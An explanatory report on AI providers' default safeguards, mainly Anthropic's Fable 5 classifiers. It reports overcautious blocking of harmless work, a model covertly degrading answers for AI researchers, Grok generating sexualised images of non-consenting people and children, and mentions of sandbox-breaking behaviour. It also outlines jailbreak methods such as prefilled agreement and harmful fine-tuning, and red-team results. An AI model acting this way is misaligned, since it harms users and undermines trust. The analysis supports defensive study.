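Providers of rented models are removing the temperature, top-p and top-k controls anyway. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, lists all three as unsupported from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that the company dropped them from version 1.0 of its Python library in August 2026. Google deprecated the same three controls in July 2026, which means it discourages their use and may later remove them.

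Neither company mentions safety in its notice, and Anthropic lists the controls among other "long-deprecated" features it was removing, so the change should not be counted as a victory for secure defaults. Many developers set a low temperature to get nearly the same answer every time, which makes a product easier to test, and they lose that option. A cap on high temperatures would have preserved it and removed most of the risk.

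### Writing the start of the model's answer

Some interfaces allow prefilling, in which a developer supplies the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Developers used it mostly to control format, for example by opening with a bracket so that the model would produce structured data. An adversarial user can supply an opening that already agrees to a forbidden request, so that the model's output continues from that agreement and skips the point where it could have begun with a refusal.

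Claude models from version 4.6 onwards do not accept prefilled answers, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), release notes for a tool for building agents. The change broke existing software. Agno reports silent failures and malformed requests, which it fixed by automatically adding a user message after the prefilled text. In *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* (2026), a customer of Google's coding tool Antigravity complained that over 70% of requests were failing, and posted an error message that gave prefilling as the cause. The customer couldn't tell whether Anthropic or Google had changed something.

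Most of the disruption to honest users from restricting prefilling is temporary, because developers who used it to get a fixed format can switch to Anthropic's "structured outputs". This makes prefilling one of the easiest settings to restrict.

The restriction leaves a gap, because a developer sends the whole conversation with each request and can invent earlier answers from the model. Anthropic has begun to check part of this history. With Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, accounts created since 31 August get an error if they send back the model's earlier reasoning after changing the instructions or messages that came before it. Older accounts do not face this automatic rejection, presumably because it would break existing products.

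### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a provider's model on a customer's own examples, for instance to teach it a house style or a specialised task. Since models learn to refuse requests through training, further training can remove those refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that training on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less severely.

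Damage from fine-tuning is more serious than a high temperature, which affects a single answer, because it persists in every later conversation. An honest operator may also pass the damaged model on to customers without knowing. Providers can screen the training examples for harmful content, but screening will not catch examples that contain none and still damage the model by accident. A provider that offers fine-tuning should therefore also test the finished model before anyone can use it.

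Google removed tuning from its Gemini developer interface. It introduced the feature for Gemini 1.0 Pro in March 2024 and for Gemini 1.5 Flash that August, then shut down the last tunable model in May 2025. Google gave no reason in the changelog. Customers who relied on tuning had to write longer instructions or use another service, which was a heavy burden if testing the tuned models would have been enough.

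### Grok's image editor

All the settings above are for developers. In late December 2025, the social network X gave ordinary users a button that used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit images posted on the site. Many used it to undress women in photographs, and some did the same to children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

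On 9 January 2026, Grok's public account on X began making and editing images only for paying subscribers. The Verge and Ars Technica reported that free users could still edit images with the button on X itself. They could also do so in Grok's separate app and website. On 14 January, X announced that nobody, including subscribers, would be able to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

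Reuters reported in February that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many sexualised images, but the chatbot had still produced them when reporters tested it privately in January. The reporters used photographs of themselves and one another, and told Grok that the people shown had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round of tests and 29 of 43 in a second round later that month. These results cannot be combined with the campaign group's figures to calculate a percentage reduction, because the group counted images before the restrictions and Reuters measured responses to requests after them.

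The restrictions came five days apart, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Charging for requests to the public account may have put off some casual abusers and made the rest easier to identify, but anyone who did not want to pay could use the button instead. A ban on editing pictures to undress real people, if it works, takes almost nothing away from honest users. X could also have launched the button with a narrower default that let people edit pictures only in their own posts, or in other people's posts if the poster had agreed. Someone determined could still have saved a stranger's photo and uploaded it again, but abuse would have taken more than one click.

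## How do default filters decide what to block, and whom do they inconvenience?

Restricting a feature such as Grok's image editor is fairly simple, because the same restriction applies to every user. But most misuse of a chatbot goes through the ordinary text box, which a provider cannot remove. The provider has to decide whether to block each request, and some of those decisions will be wrong.

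Claude Fable 5 is a good case to study because Anthropic knowingly launched it with filters stricter than it thought ideal, and has since published a good deal about them. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and it was the most capable the company had made generally available. Its skills in cybersecurity and biology could help people cause serious harm, so the public got a heavily filtered version. A small group of vetted organisations got the same model with fewer filters, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

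### From request to answer

The provider's server receives everything the model will read, including the user's message, the operator's instructions, attached files and search results, and any of it can trigger a block. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on the July 2026 model Claude Opus 5, notes that the filters also check the model's memory and data from connected tools. A user can therefore ask a harmless question and be blocked because of something in a file.

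Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September update, describes two stages of screening for cybersecurity. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A second classifier, itself a language model, then examines the traffic the probe passed on, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the second classifier on harmful exchanges, variations that imitate jailbreaks, and attacks from automated testers.

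Like Microsoft's, these classifiers also check the model's answers, because an innocent-looking question can still lead to a dangerous one.

When a score is above the threshold, the system can refuse or fall back to a weaker model. In Anthropic's own apps, Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and the app told the user about the switch. Honest users usually still get a decent answer. This is safe as long as the weaker model cannot give dangerous help and the classifier flags the request. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers fired so consistently in its tests of hacking ability that the model performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

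Operators who build products on Anthropic's developer interface (API) get a different default. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the current version, tells them to configure the fallback themselves. If the paint shop used this model without configuring a fallback, its customers would get no answer to a flagged question. This default is more cautious, but a shop that hadn't planned for it might think its chatbot had broken.

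### Why most alarms are false

When malicious requests are rare, even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 10 million daily requests are malicious. If the filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless requests, it produces 950 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

The share of alarms that are real is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *r* is the share of malicious requests that the filter flags, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Because *p* is tiny, most alarms are false unless *f* is tiny too. For half the alarms to be real in this example, the filter could flag only about 1 harmless request in 10,500, instead of 1 in 200.

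Moving the threshold changes *r* and *f* together. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Threshold | Malicious requests caught | Malicious requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 990 (99%) | 10 | About 200,000 (2%) | 0.5% |
| Middle | 950 (95%) | 50 | About 50,000 (0.5%) | 1.9% |
| Lax | 800 (80%) | 200 | About 5,000 (0.05%) | 14% |

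Going from the middle threshold to the strict one stops 40 more malicious requests a day but blocks about 150,000 more harmless ones, or about 3,750 for each additional malicious request stopped. Blocking that many may be reasonable to slow down someone who wants to build a biological weapon, but it would be absurd to prevent a rude poem. A strict threshold is easier to justify if blocked requests go to another model, because people who send harmless requests still get an answer.

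Two-stage screening can reach the middle row without running a large classifier on every request. If the probe flags 98% of malicious requests and 5% of harmless ones, it sends about 500,000 of the 10 million to the second classifier. If that classifier then confirms 97% of the malicious requests it receives and 10% of the harmless ones, the two stages together catch 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless ones.

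*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives real figures for a different Anthropic tool, in which the model rates each conversation for possible misuse after it has answered. On Fable 5, with a false-positive rate of 1%, the tool flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which can itself be wrong. A 1% false-positive rate is tolerable here because the tool does not interrupt anyone. A filter that blocked requests with the same false-positive rate would stop about 100,000 harmless ones a day at the provider in the example.

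### Four classes of request and a safety margin

Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four classes. In July 2026 it described Fable 5's treatment of them as follows:

| Class | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with permission, to find its weaknesses), writing programs that exploit a flaw | Block |
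| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

The wording of a request often does not show whether it is malicious. A penetration tester and a criminal may ask for exactly the same thing, and a classifier that reads only the conversation cannot check who is asking or whether the target system's owner agreed. Anthropic therefore chose to block the whole high-risk class of requests until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

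Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filter to block a large fraction of low-risk requests. The filter lets a request through only if it looks clearly safe, so it also blocks requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The company made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A margin also reduces the harm from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour and get a request just past the filter's threshold. If that threshold is set well within the range of harmless requests, the attacker gains little of value, such as help with a routine security check.

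The margin makes it harder to define a false positive. In July, Anthropic counted harmless requests in the margin as false positives. Its September system card defines them more narrowly as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", and treats some blocks on harmless requests as precautionary. A security engineer whose harmless request is blocked is inconvenienced under either definition. Comparing published false-positive rates requires knowing whether they include the margin, since a provider could lower its rate by calling more of its blocks intentional.

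One of the original rules was also difficult to apply. Fable 5 was supposed to help find software flaws that other widely available models could find and block searches for flaws that they couldn't, but it is hard to know how obscure a flaw is before anybody has found it. Fable 5.1 uses a simpler rule that lets everyone search for flaws in source code, the human-readable text of a program, and blocks searches in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. A classifier can usually distinguish the two, and defenders normally have the source code of their own products, while attackers often don't. The rule will still be wrong about some people, such as a researcher who wants to check a program that an employer bought from another company.

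### Who runs into the filter

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes blocks on real misuse, so the share of sessions with a false positive was somewhat lower. The rate was presumably close to zero for someone planning a holiday, but it was far higher for a biologist because Anthropic had chosen to block nearly all questions about biology and chemistry.

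People who use a model for long tasks are also more likely to encounter a false alarm than the average rate suggests. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, each independently. A session of 10 requests has a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, and a session of 100 has a 39% chance. Real errors are concentrated among certain users, such as people working on security software, but an agent that works for hours still makes many more requests that could be wrongly flagged. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its trials on Terminal-Bench, a test in which models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer.

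The same filters also affected independent testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. The gap implies that the filter blocked about four in ten questions. These are exam questions for testing models, so nearly all the blocks were presumably false positives.

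A fallback hurt performance much less than a refusal. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those where the filter diverted work to Opus 4.8. Its combined pass rate was 22.0%, so the filter diverted about 15% of tasks and lowered the overall pass rate by less than one percentage point. That drop is a rough estimate because the diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest.

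User complaints show what kinds of mistakes the filter made, but not how often it made them. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a session the filter blocked even though the user had typed only "hello!" (the headline is misleading because the 5% covers all blocks). Another user reported that Fable 5 would not help edit a security architect's résumé.

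Security researchers complained that simple code analysis set off the filters, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. The article blames keyword filters. Anthropic describes the filters as trained classifiers, but those can also be too sensitive to a profession's vocabulary. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, also called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

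Outside measurements of the filter go out of date quickly. seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which tested the filter on harmless exam questions, warns that the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and can change even when the model does not. An operator who tests a product in June may find that it blocks different things in July.

### How Anthropic loosened the filters

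Anthropic defends the strict launch by saying that it let people have the model sooner. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. For the large majority of users, this is a good argument, because these users got a better model and rarely noticed the filter. Biologists and security staff gained little in their own fields, but they could still use Opus 4.8 as before.

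Fable 5's filters became more disruptive for honest programmers before they improved. The model was withdrawn in June after a report of a bypass, and it returned on 1 July with an additional classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Opus 5 came out later that month with a less restrictive filter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* predicted that its cybersecurity classifiers would intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. A laxer threshold made sense because Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into attacks, so each malicious request that slipped through would do less damage. Opus 5 also replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology questions, which gave people better answers without changing what the filter caught.

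On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier for Fable 5. The company had rewritten the rules that define forbidden content, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions.

When Fable 5.1 arrived in September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that customers had been trying to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks for Fable 5.2, the current model, than for Fable 5.1. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives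 with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, puts the reductions at about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology.

If the August and November figures for biology are comparable, the filter now blocks about 9% as many biology requests as it did at launch (0.15 × 0.6). The cybersecurity figures are harder to combine because the July classifier raised the rate and the September figure applied only to some users.

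Besides raising the threshold, a provider can reduce false positives by building a classifier that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests more accurately, or by allowing things it used to forbid. Anthropic has done the latter, for example with requests about flaws in source code. The retrained biology classifier is probably also more accurate, since Anthropic checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. The company also says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's.

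The September system card compares Fable 5.1 with Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model. Sonnet 5's filter blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5.1's, but it missed some of the searches for flaws in compiled binaries that it should have stopped. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught everything in Anthropic's broader test of harmful cybersecurity requests, but as a result its users encountered more false positives than users of Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

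The remaining burden falls mostly on specialists whose ordinary work looks dangerous. In August, Fable 5 still fell back on questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A better classifier may not solve this. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A poisoner might ask many of the same questions as those scientists. Anthropic relies on trusted access for these specialists.

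### Hidden restrictions

Fable 5 launched with another restriction that users could not see. When the system detected work on cutting-edge language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, Fable 5 still answered, but the system made its answers less useful. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. The company estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

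The reaction was furious, and Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a spokesperson: "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal, according to a company statement quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi). Anthropic also rewrote the system card and recorded the change in its list of revisions.

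Some critics objected to the secrecy and others to the restriction itself. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, disliked a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with its maker's goals. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, took a similar view. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic had the right to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, even frustrating ones, but calls the hidden restriction the damaging part.

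Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic could use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Making the restriction visible does not resolve that complaint, because rivals still get the weaker model.

Hiding a filter does have an advantage against adversarial users. If they can see that a request was blocked, they know that wording failed and can keep rewording it until it is no longer blocked. If the model gives a slightly worse answer instead, they cannot tell a filter from an ordinary mistake and have to test every answer. Testing a short program might take a minute, but testing advice on training a large model could require an expensive experiment.

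In this case the advantage was probably small. Anthropic had announced that the restriction existed, so anyone building a rival model knew to be suspicious. A large laboratory could also have compared Fable 5's answers with those of other models, or asked its own engineers. Students and small research groups would have found these checks much harder, though they were not really the rivals Anthropic had in mind.

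When a filter wrongly flags an honest user's request, secretly weakening the answer is worse for the user than visibly blocking it. Someone who sees a block can rephrase the question or use another model, but someone who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it for weeks. They also won't complain, so the provider doesn't learn about its mistake.

The 0.03% figure also understates the harm, because no user could tell whether they were affected. Any AI researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 had reason to wonder whether it was deliberate, and anyone testing the model's skill at AI research could no longer trust the result.

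Anthropic's spokesperson warned that with the visible version, users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. One possible reason is that a filter that reveals its decisions has to block more borderline requests to withstand people who probe it. A provider can limit what these people learn by telling users that it has blocked a request without revealing the score or the exact rule, and by investigating accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter.

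## How long do default filters hold against determined attackers?

Someone who keeps rewording a blocked request may eventually get it past the filter. A filter is therefore stronger the more time, skill and money an attacker needs to get past it, and the less useful the help they then receive. Testers measure this by the attacks' success rate, the hours an expert needs, and how harmful the resulting output is.

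### What the measures miss

The success rate, the share of attempts that get forbidden help, depends heavily on what testers count as a success. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used automated attacks on three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of five AI models reviewed every apparent success, and at least four had to agree before it counted. Without a check like this, testers can count answers that sound alarming but would not help anybody.

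An average attack success rate also doesn't show how the successes are distributed, and one filter can be much weaker than another with the same rate. Suppose 1% of attempts get through and an attacker needs ten different pieces of forbidden help. If every attempt has the same 1% chance, the attacker will need about 1,000 attempts. But if one jailbreak in 100 works every time, the attacker will need about 100 attempts to find it and then one for each remaining piece of help.

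Counting the expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak avoids this problem, but the result depends on who the experts are, which attacks they already know and how lucky they get. It also measures only the effort needed for the first success, and once someone publishes a jailbreak, other attackers can use it without repeating that work. Testers also define "universal" differently. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI requires a jailbreak to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Anthropic requires it to unblock most or all cybersecurity tasks, some of which take many steps, so its definition is probably stricter.

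Neither measure captures how useful the help was to the attacker. A jailbreak that produces a textbook explanation and one that produces a working attack on a bank may each count as one success. Judging severity requires comparing the help with what the attacker could have got elsewhere, which changes as other models improve.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) has the best public figures on how long experts take to get past filters. The institute is a government body that tests advanced models, often in partnership with the companies that make them. By December 2025, its testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested.

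These jailbreaks had become harder to find, at least for requests for help with biological misuse. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart. Its experts broke the first in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took them over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new attack. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents this as an improvement between model generations, but the figure comes from a single pair of models in one of the most heavily defended fields.

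The institute's other comparisons show how uneven protection was:

| What differed | Time to break the weaker case | Time to break the stronger case |
|---|---|---|
| Company (both tested on biological misuse) | 30 minutes | More than ten times as long |
| Type of request (same model) | 10 minutes for another kind of misuse | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Access to the model | 20 minutes for an open-weight model | 5 hours for a well-defended closed model |

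Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its filters are easy to remove, and its developer cannot fix a jailbreak in copies that people already have.

More capable models were not much better at resisting attacks. In data from a public attack competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models. The institute concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it, which is encouraging because a company can decide to put in more.

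The AI Security Institute's 2026 results are less encouraging about how many hours of expert work an attack requires. In February, its *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do much of the searching, a filter that takes an expert seven hours to break may take the next attacker far less of their own time. The institute's red team (staff who attack systems to test them) had not published an update to the 40-fold comparison by late November 2026. The most recent evidence therefore comes from tests of individual models, and Anthropic has published the most detail about Fable 5.

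### Fable 5's tests before release

Anthropic expected Fable 5's filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbeatable. Testers worked mainly on a set of hacking tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
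| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on one task each |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | At least ten days | A working attack on the Firefox browser and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
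| AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |

Anthropic estimates that participants in its public bounty spent around 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. They were attacking Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. The two models had the same second-stage classifier, but the first-stage probe has to be trained separately for each model. Anthropic also acknowledges that participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which real attackers might do.

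An estimated 1,000 hours spread over 100,000 attempts averages 36 seconds per attempt. Quick attempts by many people are a good test of whether an amateur will stumble on a jailbreak, but a poor substitute for a small team of experts working for weeks.

Anthropic's automated test gave the attacker more freedom. The attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse, could send up to 400 messages per task and go back to an earlier point whenever it was blocked. It completed 5.4% of the tasks against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8 with its ordinary filters, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. Opus 4.8's filters were deliberately laxer, so the tenfold difference shows how much stricter Fable 5's filters were, but not how well they would hold against a better attacker.

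Anthropic warned that the tasks in this test were "mostly simple and not representative of real cyber usage", and said it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones. This suggests that 5.4% overstates the danger, because a simple task such as encrypting files on a server looks much like ordinary administration. But a patient human could improve on an automated attacker's ideas.

The AI Security Institute's result is the most worrying. Its testers attacked the launch version of the filters and within a few hours had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one. The institute cautioned that these results were interim and that the time taken does not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.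 Another partner had tried 30 public jailbreaks on single questions, and none worked. The filters were evidently very good at stopping known attacks but less good at stopping new ones from experts.

Anthropic published further tests of Fable 5.1 in September. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking it and found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions the testers obtained a working exploit, but only after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done about as much on their own, which would mean Fable 5.1 contributed little. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan got useful information for two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

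The AI Security Institute has no comparable pre-release result for this generation. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute did not get Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of the same model, before launch. The September results are harder to trust without the institute's testing, because it got further with Fable 5's filters than most of the contracted testers.

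### The withdrawal of June 2026

Fable 5 came out on Tuesday 9 June. Someone soon announced a jailbreak, but Anthropic said it was not real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A separate report by Amazon researchers had much bigger consequences. The researchers had bypassed the filters and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

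After the US government learned of the report, the Commerce Department applied export controls on Friday 12 June that barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic complied but objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained an additional classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next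 day.

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this help from attackers, who could use another model, but every honest user lost access. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that both the old and new filters were extraordinarily strong.

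This is a good argument about the particular answers in Amazon's report, but a weaker one about the jailbreak, because it doesn't show what else the same technique could have unlocked. According to Techzine's *Fix this code*, the testers used code with known flaws, so it is unsurprising that weaker models could find them too. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, and its testing supports that for the cases in the report. It has not published a test of the technique on flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

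Anthropic's defence is also in some tension with its own rules. The company described the reported behaviour as routine defensive work at the border of what the filters should block. But one of Amazon's examples demonstrated an exploit, and Anthropic classes writing exploits as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5's filters were supposed to block.

Techzine calls the method "surprisingly simple", which could support either side. A simple method is more dangerous because more people can use it, but this one may have been simple because the request resembled ordinary defensive work. Outsiders could not easily judge which explanation was right. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said she was the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report.

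The government had a reasonable case for a brief pause while it found out how far the jailbreak went. The case for removing the model for nearly three weeks is much weaker, unless officials had evidence they did not share. A ban on foreign nationals was also an odd remedy for a faulty filter, since it would have left the filter unchanged for every American user.

### The severity scale

The dispute lasted so long partly because nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should intervene. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, starting with CJS-0 for informational jailbreaks and then rising from CJS-1 (low severity) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

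A jailbreak gets a score on each of four questions:

| Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth: how many different attacks does it help with? | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and types of attack |
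| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort does it take to use? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker learn it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for example if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational.

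Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

Measuring a jailbreak's severity against existing tools makes sense because it keeps companies and governments from panicking over help that is freely available. But whenever a careless company releases a capable model with weak filters, jailbreaks of every comparable model are rated less severe, even though the world has become more dangerous.

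On Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would probably have been rated informational, because weaker models could do the same. That rating would have vindicated the affected company, which helped write the scale. This does not make the scale wrong, but scorers should try a new jailbreak on hard tasks before giving it a low score. Otherwise, the score may depend on how difficult a task its finder attempted.

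The scale has already changed how Anthropic reports its results. At the end of June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September, it said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. The September claim is weaker, because a universal jailbreak that is hard to discover or use could fall below the critical level.

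### Is a beatable filter worth having?

A filter deters people who will try a few known jailbreaks and then give up. For a leaderboard published in July 2026, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak using a toolkit that automatically combines known techniques. Its researchers built the toolkit and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. They estimated the cost at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

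These figures are for an attacker who makes little effort and has FAR.AI's toolkit. An expert would do better, and FAR.AI withheld some attacks. But these factors are too small to explain a gap of more than 240-fold.

Someone whom Fable 5 refuses can try the more weakly defended Grok 4.5 next, so a strong filter mostly prevents misuse of abilities that weakly defended models lack. It may still help in other cases, because some people will give up, and each failed attempt gives the provider a chance to notice them and close their accounts.

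Default filters delay experts with time and money but don't stop them. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such safeguards are "speed bumps rather than barricades". But even a short delay can be valuable if the provider fixes jailbreaks quickly. Suppose attackers need ten days to find a universal jailbreak and the provider blocks it two days later. If this keeps happening, they have access for two days in every 12, or 17% of the time. If they need only ten minutes to find a new one, they have access more than 99% of the time. This assumes the provider learns about each jailbreak. An attacker who keeps one secret could use it for much longer.

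A filter on a closed model can keep a dangerous ability from attackers only until they can run an open-weight model that has it. In its December 2025 report, the AI Security Institute cited outside estimates that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The institute calls the time before open-weight models gain the same ability an "adaptation buffer", in which governments and defenders can prepare.

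The value of a few months' delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. In cybersecurity they can fix many software flaws, which makes those flaws far less useful to attackers. Anthropic gave defenders a head start by providing Mythos models to organisations that maintain critical software while keeping those abilities from the public. A few months helps less in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine for a new disease usually takes longer than that. A filter on biological help may still be worth more overall, because the harm it delays could be much greater.

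About a week before Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release equally capable models with fewer protections within six to 12 months. That period begins in December 2026. As such models appear, Fable 5's filters on the same abilities will provide less protection but still block harmless requests. Anthropic should therefore loosen them gradually and keep the strictest filters for abilities that only its newest models have.

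## When should a verified customer get weaker safeguards?

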